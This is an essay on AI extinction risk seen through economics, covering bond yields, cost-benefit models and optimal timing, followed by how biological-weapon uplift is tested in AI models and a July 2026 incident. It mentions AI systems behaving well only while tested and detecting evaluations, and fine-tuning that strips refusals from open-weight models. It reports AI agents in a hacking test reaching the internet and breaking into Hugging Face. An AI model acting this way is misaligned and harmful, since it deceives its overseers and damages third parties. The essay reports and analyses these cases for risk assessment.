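Few investors think thirty years ahead, but they may not need to. A trader who plans to hold a thirty-year bond for one year cares what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer cares what the one after will pay. Chow and colleagues point out that ordinary savers can be completely short-sighted as long as financial markets are forward-looking. But a trader who is right about 2050 may have to wait decades for others to agree, and can go broke in the meantime.

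Some of the largest holders of long-term bonds aren't forecasting. In September the US Treasury tried to buy back up to $6 billion of these bonds and received too few offers. Kotok (2026) speculates in *The Scott Bessent Trade* that the owners were holding them to match payments due decades from now. A pension fund doing this would keep its bonds whatever its managers thought about AI. This objection matters less for ten-year bonds, which still cover the period in which many AI researchers now expect the decisive events.

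### How a small chance affects the yield

A more serious weakness is that long-term yields barely respond to a small chance of catastrophe. If *p* is the chance of extinction before a bond makes its single payment in *T* years, the yield rises by

−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

| Chance of extinction before the payment | Points added to the 10-year yield | Points added to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
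| 10% | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

A 10% chance of 30% growth for thirty years adds almost the same 0.35 points to the 30-year yield, because people would be thousands of times richer and one more dollar would hardly matter to them. The yield rose by more than that between February and August 2026. So it is good evidence that investors don't think either outcome is likely, but it is too imprecise to separate a 1% chance from a 10% chance. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites interest rates and share prices to support the figure in its title, but over twenty years, the difference between 1% and 10% changes the yield by about half a point.

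Shorter bonds are more informative. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two estimates of the chance that, before 2029, AI systems improve so fast that they surpass every human expert. Ege Erdil puts it at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If such an event brought 30% growth from the start of 2029, the formula would give a ten-year real yield of about 5% for a 20% chance and about 9% for a 50% chance. The actual yield is 2.95%, so investors either think the event is less likely than these estimates or expect it to affect the economy more slowly. Erdil does not expect full automation until around 2040.

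Even a ten-year yield is consistent with a risk that many people would find appalling. Parekh (2026), in *'Not So Fast' in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic & the AI Economy*, mentions an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%. A chance of exactly 10% would add 1.05 percentage points to the yield. A yield of 2.95% could therefore consist of 1% impatience and 1.95% growth with no danger, or of 1% impatience, 0.9% growth and a 10% chance of extinction. Nobody can observe the parts separately. How much society should spend to reduce such a risk is a different calculation, and a danger too small to detect in bond yields could still justify a great deal of spending.

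The price also depends on how wealth is distributed among people with different beliefs. With a *γ* of 1, it is roughly what it would be if everyone held the wealth-weighted average belief. A few well-informed pessimists hardly change that average. In most markets, being right would make them richer and give their views more weight, but people who correctly predict extinction would not survive to profit from it.

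### A price is not a security test

To someone trained in security, all of this is evidence about investors rather than about AI. A bond price combines what people already believe, and they can trade bonds without searching an AI system for weaknesses. If there had been a market in the security of HAWK, the withdrawn signature scheme, its prices would probably have reflected little concern until Anthropic announced its attack in July, because they would have accurately summarized the opinion of experts who had missed the flaw.

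The economist can reply that the price is meant to check the claim that any informed person can see transformative AI coming within a few years, not to serve as a security test. It is a better check than a survey because investors lose money when they are wrong. Investors can also learn from security tests once the results are public. But if an AI system behaves well whenever someone is testing it, its developers will have nothing alarming to publish and investors will have nothing to react to. Yields would then stay low whether the system was safe or was waiting for a chance to misbehave.

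AI agents may also make prices less informative. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that they can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. Prices would then be harder to interpret in markets where these agents trade. He recommends keeping some markets separate so that people still have a human system to fall back on.

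## A cost-benefit calculation of AI extinction risk

A 1% chance of human extinction within ten years would add about 0.1 percentage points to a ten-year bond yield, which traders would probably never notice, but a road-safety official would consider the same risk an enormous danger. Economists who ask how much society should pay to make AI safer start from the methods that road-safety officials use.

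### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $10,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. American agencies use about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules.

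In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). The risk may well be higher. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

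The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's condition for the best amount is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so *V* is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an *η* of 0.01, which Jones considers a low estimate, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. So people should spend roughly 1.8% of GDP, even if they don't care about future generations.

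### From 15.8% to nothing

Jones then builds a fuller model in which the danger arrives after ten years. The risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of that removable part. Optimal spending in this baseline case is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Because the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

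These percentages are too high given the model's own inputs. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes the baseline as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is worth $10 million, that cut is worth $25,000 to each person, but a year's GDP costs each person about $85,000. The error comes from mismatched units. The model calculates the risk reduction from ten years of spending, but it measures the value of life in single years of income and in effect counts the cost of only one year of spending.

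Jones's test for whether to spend anything multiplies the effectiveness of a year's GDP (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by what people would pay to remove the removable risk (0.6 of a year's income). The result is 3, and spending is worthwhile if it exceeds 1. Counting the cost of all ten years cancels the 10 and leaves 0.3, which fails the test. The rough figure of 1.8% has the same problem, and falls to about 0.18% a year if the spending lasts a decade.

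| Case | Share of GDP each year by Jones's formula | Share when all ten years are charged |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 5% risk | about 33% | about 8% |

Optimal spending would also be zero in most of the simulations, since none of them uses a risk above 2%. But at 5%, the lower of the survey's medians, optimal spending in the corrected model is still about 8% of GDP a year, more than twice what the United States spends on its armed forces. So the corrected model still supports heavy spending, but only with a higher estimate of the risk than Jones used.

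Jones's most modest conclusion is that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, is easy to justify. Americans' lives are together worth about $3.4 quadrillion by the agencies' figure, so $100 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points. The baseline model implies a reduction of only about 0.001 points. However, Jones got that number by drawing a smooth curve through a guess about what spending a whole year's GDP, some $30 trillion, would achieve. The curve is very weak evidence about what the first $100 billion would achieve, since that money would go to the most promising research.

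### Growth against extinction

Jones had addressed the separate question of whether to build AI at all in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of American life at about six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss of life from another year of AI is equivalent to 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so people should continue. As they grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

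How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, the parameter *γ* from the interest-rate formula. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. People then run the AI for 40 years, increasing their consumption 55-fold and accepting a 33% total risk of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

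If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, even people with logarithmic utility should switch the AI off at once, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Nobody can measure the yearly danger precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, but that difference determines whether people should use the AI for four decades of growth or not at all.

In a second model, the danger comes only once, when people first adopt the AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

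| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and death rates halved | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

(The 2025 slides summarise the results for 2 and 3 as "2% or less", which is true only of 3.)

Unlimited wealth adds little in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. On Jones's scale with a *γ* of 2, being dead scores 0, an average American life today scores 6 and a life of infinite consumption scores 7. Gaining one more point doesn't justify a large risk of losing all 6, especially since ordinary growth will deliver part of that point anyway.

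Medical progress has no such limit. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the chance of losing all their years to AI, so the acceptable risk goes back up to more than a quarter. Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a *γ* of 2 and unlimited consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if AI halves death rates.

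Jones notes that in his models, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would disagree, because if 10% of the population died, the survivors could rebuild.

### The zero point of utility

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path to extinction into steps. Transformative AI has to arrive, it has to take over the important decisions, and its goals have to be wrong, either from the start or later, when nobody can correct them. If each of these four possibilities has a probability of one half, given the steps before it, the chance of extinction is about 19%. Other combinations of probabilities give nearly the same total but leave people with a different choice. For example, if AI is certain to arrive but will probably stay under human control, the chance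 of extinction can be 20% alongside a good chance of moderate growth and no catastrophe.

They then ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner who discounts the future at 3% a year would accept in exchange for 30% growth. With logarithmic utility, the answer is 45%. It drops to 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, and to about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2. They consider risk aversion above 1 more realistic, and conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

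For a risk aversion of 2, Jones found an acceptable extinction risk of 4.9%, more than 4,000 times Growiec and Prettner's figure. Most of the gap comes from an assumption about how poor someone has to be before life is no better than death. On Jones's scale, that point is one-seventh of average American consumption. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a point of about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, which would mean that people today already have nearly everything wealth can give them. If the point were 1/47 instead, their planner would accept a risk of about 1.2%, a thousand times their original figure. The difference in growth rates can't explain the gap, since faster growth should make people accept more risk.

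No experiment can determine how poor people would have to be to prefer death. Economists can estimate risk aversion from how people invest and insure themselves, but few people ever make a choice that reveals this threshold.

The discount rate also leads to a strange result. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the same planner would accept AI that is certain to cause human extinction, as long as the extinction happens at least 196 years after the takeover. Discounted at 3% a year, the welfare of people living 196 years from now counts for about 0.3% as much as that of people today.

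### The dismal theorem

Climate economists had an earlier version of this dispute. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), Martin Weitzman of Harvard argued that the worst outcomes could dominate the calculation. Scientists are uncertain how much the planet will warm, and they have only limited data for estimating how large that uncertainty is. Accounting for this raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes and gives the distribution a fat tail. The expected loss can then have no upper limit, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

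For example, with a risk aversion of 2, utility falls by 9 units if consumption drops to a tenth of today's level, by 99 if it drops to a hundredth, and by 999 if it drops to a thousandth.

| Consumption falls to | Loss | Chance with a fat tail | Expected loss | Chance with a thin tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 |
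| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000999 |

With the thin tail, each row adds about a tenth as much as the one before, so the total stays close to 0.1. With the fat tail, every further row adds about 0.1, so the total grows without limit. When the expected loss is infinite, expected-value reasoning behaves like maximin, because any chance of the disaster outweighs everything else. Harsanyi's objection to maximin then applies to expected-value reasoning too.

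The climate economist William Nordhaus responded that the theorem holds only under "limited conditions" on the uncertainty and on people's risk aversion. The tail has to be fat enough, and people must be willing to give up almost everything they own to avoid a tiny chance of near-total poverty. Nordhaus (2010) agreed that cost-benefit analysis fails where those conditions hold, and examined how often they do. In practice, people accept tiny chances of disaster every day. Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal version.

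Weitzman's theorem, taken literally, matters less for AI than it may seem to. On Jones's scale, death is a finite loss of 6 units, so a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 0.06 units, which a planner can compare with the cost of preventing it. The infinite loss in the climate example comes from treating extreme poverty as far worse than death. Weitzman suggested limiting the loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen.

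His basic idea is harder to dismiss. Researchers have tested only AI systems that people can still control, and those tests may reveal very little about the range of things a much stronger system could do. An analyst who leaves the extremes out of the average because there are no data on them in effect gives them a probability of zero. But Nordhaus's reply implies that anyone who says the tail dominates also has to explain why it is fat and how large the loss would be.

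### Why economists neglected extinction

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, addressed economists' neglect of human extinction in his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Economists have long studied wars, depressions and pandemics, but people eventually rebuild after each of these. Economic methods work best for small changes and for risks that can be priced. They work less well for unlikely events of enormous size, especially under Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. Leigh still thinks that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would be a mistake, because it is a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

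He also explains why markets would spend too little on survival even if everyone agreed about the risk. Most of the people who would benefit haven't been born and can't vote, sue or buy insurance. A country that makes AI safer also protects every other country, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A company that builds a more capable model keeps much of the profit, while its rivals share the benefits of its safety research. This equilibrium reasoning doesn't assume that anyone is careless or misjudges the danger.

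Leigh quoted Jones's figure of more than 8% of GDP as the baseline, but it is the average of the simulations. Leigh's argument about incentives doesn't depend on that number. Companies and governments would have the same reasons to spend too little even if the right amount were a tenth as large.

Leigh objects to applying ordinary discount rates to human lives because, at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. But Leigh also cites an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. If they all counted equally, almost any chance of preventing extinction would justify almost any expense, which is the same problem the dismal theorem raises. Jones avoids this problem by counting only people who are already alive.

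### Harms that nobody has listed

All these calculations assign a probability to a known event. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't list the possible events for the most advanced AI. The paper considers this worse than Knightian uncertainty, where only the probabilities are unknown. A regulator assessing a new drug knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. Nobody has a similar list of harms for AI, and people tend to assume the worst disaster they will face is the worst one they have already seen.

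Carpenter and colleagues take their remedy from terrorism insurance. A US government programme required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the south-west. No such attack had happened, but the details let insurers work out which buildings and workers it would affect. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write equally detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and separate teams of underwriters to estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

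This could lower estimates as well as raise them, because a detailed story may turn out to need several unlikely steps, while a vague fear is hard to rule out. Separating the writers from the underwriters also partly answers Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinkers replace probability with imagination. It can't show how many disasters nobody has thought of, and an underwriter with no past cases to consult may still be swayed by a vivid story.

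Jones's *δ* is a single probability that covers every route to extinction, so it doesn't need a complete list of them. But a good estimate of *η*, the effectiveness of spending, depends on knowing which dangers the money is meant to prevent, because vaccines might stop an engineered virus but would do little about an AI system that deceives its developers.

### Maximin and the cost of delay

A pure worst-case rule needs none of these numbers, but it can't be used to decide how much to spend. In Jones's baseline, half of the risk remains however much people spend, so the worst outcome is extinction with or without the spending. A strict maximin planner would therefore spend nothing, because in that outcome spending on safety only makes people poorer before they die. A planner who minimized the probability of extinction would never stop spending, because each extra dollar lowers the risk a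 little.

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, spending depends only on the highest risk estimate the planner takes seriously. If the evidence allows any risk from 0.1% to 5%, the planner acts as if the risk were 5% and, in the corrected model, spends about 8% of GDP a year. If the evidence allows nothing above 2%, the planner spends nothing.

Delaying superintelligence may also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison. A maximin planner who considers only people now alive has no good way to choose between building and delaying, because everyone dies in the worst case of either choice, some sooner and some later.

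Bostrom chooses by expected length of life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 years if it went well. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If medicine would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. Discounting matters here as well. With constant death rates and a discount rate of 3%, the limit for the 1,400-year case falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the extra years are so far away.

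These limits leave out everyone who hasn't been born. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that leaving them out is the right point of view all things considered. The limits also come from comparing building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When he assumes safety research continues during a delay, the best wait is often a few years at most, though it is longer if the initial danger is very high. Very fast and very slow progress in safety both favour an early launch, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast, and if it is very slow, people go on dying while the AI gets hardly any safer.

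## Testing AI models for help with biological weapons

Jones uses a single probability for all routes to extinction. One route is that someone uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, and researchers have tried to measure part of it more directly. Having people build weapons and counting how many succeed would be unethical, so researchers run safer tests on beginners, on experts or on the model alone. A reassuring result from one kind of test may reveal little about the others.

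### What a model adds

An economist would compare what people can do with the model to what they could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = Pr(harm with the model) − Pr(harm without it)

If someone with textbooks and a search engine has a 2% chance of succeeding at something dangerous, and a model raises that to 2.5%, the model's marginal risk is half a percentage point. Testing whether the model answers dangerous questions correctly doesn't measure either probability, because the answers may already be in a library.

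Kapoor and colleagues wrote about open-weight models, whose internal numbers (weights) anyone can download and change. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. An analyst specifies the threat model, then works out how large the risk is and how good the defences are without open models. The analyst next examines the evidence that the model adds risk and how hard it is to defend against that added risk. Finally, the analyst states the remaining uncertainty and the assumptions. The threat model comes from computer security, and the baseline of risk and defences without open models comes from economics.

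In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with a proper baseline. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous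 requests.

The participants worked on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%).

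The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

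With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

Other measures pointed to a small benefit. In a task that involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with access to models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages of the work, and people with models got further at 21 of them. An analysis devised after the results were in combined all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval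 from 0.74 to 2.62.

Over the weeks, participants with access to AI models found them less and less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with access ranked it above any single model. That makes sense if the hard part is manual skill, which is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

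The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 mostly didn't turn ordinary beginners into competent laboratory workers. But the models have improved a great deal since then, and people have become better at using them. The trial also didn't test whether a model helps people obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

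### An average of zero

Even a much larger trial that found no average effect would not rule out a large effect on a few people. For example, if 1,000 people attempted a difficult task with a model's help, its mistakes might slightly mislead the novices, while the few trained people spotted the mistakes and benefited from the rest of its help.

| | People | Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model |
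|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 980 | 59 (6%) | 49 (5%) |
| Trained people | 20 | 4 (20%) | 14 (70%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 63 | 63 |

The average effect is zero, but more than three times as many trained people succeed. A trial of 153 people drawn at random from this group would include about three trained people. Hong and colleagues' trial included none, because they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques.

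The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the pattern. In the trial, models often gave novices wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. When experts tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic this year, those who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, according to its *System Card* (2026). Hong and colleagues found no signs that models helped some participants more than others, but they could check this only for the cell task and only among novices.

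A trial average also gives every volunteer the same weight. An expected-harm calculation would give most weight to people who want to cause harm and have some chance of succeeding, who may be nothing like the typical volunteer. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that in September 2026 the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support" biological weapons development. That wording doesn't establish that anyone intended to make a weapon, but blocking scientists suggests that the company isn't only worried about beginners.

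### Training a model for the worst case

OpenAI took a different approach in August 2025, before releasing an open-weight model called gpt-oss. Developers often test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the model as they thought a capable attacker would. They trained it to stop refusing, and then to be as good as possible at biology while using a web browser. They did the same for hacking.

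The worst case has limits, like any in security. The imagined attacker has technical experts and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This limit is sensible because an attacker who could build one wouldn't need OpenAI's.

After the training, the model refused almost nothing. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 (an open-weight Chinese model) with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do with open models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release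 it.

They didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models and overestimated gpt-oss's marginal risk, which is the safer error. More importantly, they tested the model on answering questions, not on helping a person in a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues' trial suggests is much harder.

This kind of test suits the decision OpenAI had to make, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. The test gives a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from the model with the methods available at the time. It can't be used to predict how many people will try, or what they will achieve with better methods later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends deciding in advance which changes should lead to new tests, since others can keep training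 an open model after its release.

Comparing each model with the ones already available can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each new release raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% of its previous value, every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but after twenty releases the chance is about 2.7 times what it was. The comparison is appropriate for a single developer who can't influence the others, but a government that could influence all of them should compare the whole series of releases with no releases at all.

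### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic keeps the weights of its models private, so it can add or tighten safeguards later, but it must decide when the evidence is strong enough to require them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the policy the company had in 2025, which required stricter safeguards if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

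In May 2025 this rule led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are meant to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

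In February 2026, the company changed its policy to put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall risk assessment, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of a later system card. It still uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

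Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had listed a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Those judgments rest largely on the opinions of a few specialists. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2, on a scale where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, teams of general biologists and teams of plant-disease specialists both used the model, and the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups'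 work apart.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticises the determination for using few experts and disclosing no third-party check. It also estimates that the human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by devoting substantial resources to getting the best performance they could.

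Anthropic handles doubt differently at the two thresholds. At CB-1 it treats a model as dangerous because it can't be confident that the model is safe, but at CB-2 it concludes that a model is below the threshold while admitting some uncertainty. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for a model released in June, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company acts more cautiously than its CB-2 conclusions alone would suggest, because it adds extra biology safeguards to models it places below that threshold.

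*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why the verdicts may lean towards "not crossed". Showing that a model has reached CB-2 requires evidence about the entire process of developing a weapon, which no ethical test can provide, while one weak or uncertain step is enough to argue that it hasn't. The essay proposes earlier warning levels based on measurements such as how long people take to finish a task and how often a human has to correct the model. The company would commit to a response at each level before seeing the results.

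### What no test can rule out

A company that applied its strict rule literally could never stop applying it, because no number of failed attempts can show that the success rate is zero. If *n* people try something and none succeeds, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. (Kalra and Paddock used the same arithmetic for cars without a fatal crash.) After 1,000 failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if 500 people in the world were determined to try, one or two would succeed on average.

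Showing that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 people to try and all fail, roughly 200 times as many people as Hong and colleagues had. Even then, the result would apply only to similar people using the same methods. An attacker may find a better way to question the model, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A long run of failures therefore never refutes the claim that a model is dangerous, which makes the claim similar to the password rules that Herley called unfalsifiable.

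Evidence can narrow the range of possible risks, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and which attackers to consider. Suppose safeguards cost users $100 million a year in lost help, and an attack would cost $1 trillion. The safeguards are worth having if they lower the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 10,000. No trial could measure a change that small, so the decision depends mostly on which side has the burden of proof. When safeguards are cheap and the possible harm is enormous, it is reasonable to require proof of safety. Calculations of how much to spend on extinction risk also suggest this. Requiring proof of safety helps in deciding what to do while the evidence is unclear, but it is a poor way to find out whether the danger is real.

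### A sudden step

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged it to be below the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but complains that the company hasn't explained what score would have changed its judgment. In one exercise, teams wrote plans with the model's help, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

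Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around these weaknesses, and doubts that Anthropic's tests will reveal the change in advance. A simple calculation supports that doubt. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, and a model gives its user a 90% chance at four of them but only 1% at the fifth. The chance of completing the project is 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.01, or about 0.7%. If the next model, or a clever way of using the current one, raises the fifth step to 90%, the chance becomes 59%. The average score across the steps rises only from 72% to 90%, which would look like ordinary progress.

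A single step that the attacker can't manage is enough to stop a biological weapons project, so the weakest link protects everyone else, whereas in computer security it usually helps the attacker. This is a good reason to test the weak steps separately, as the LessWrong essay suggests, instead of relying on overall scores. It is also a reason not to depend too heavily on any one weakness.

### Who pays for the precaution

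Most people who ask an AI model about biology want to understand a blood test or pass an exam. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 flagged a question as risky, they passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic changed the filters in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these switches fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic evidently thought most of the earlier switches had been unnecessary.

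Anthropic also tries to limit how much its safeguards hinder legitimate research by treating users differently. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. This gives legitimate researchers more help, but misuse by people with their skills would be the most dangerous, so the safety of this approach depends largely on how well Anthropic checks them.

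The benefit of these measures depends partly on other developers. In its scaling policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit unconditionally to following those recommendations on its own. If a rival released an equally capable model with open weights, an attacker could use that instead. Anthropic's safeguards would then prevent very little but would still burden its users.

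## California's lawsuit over the July 2026 OpenAI break-in

Testing a model for a dangerous ability can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. During the test, some of the AI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the company should have foreseen the break-in.

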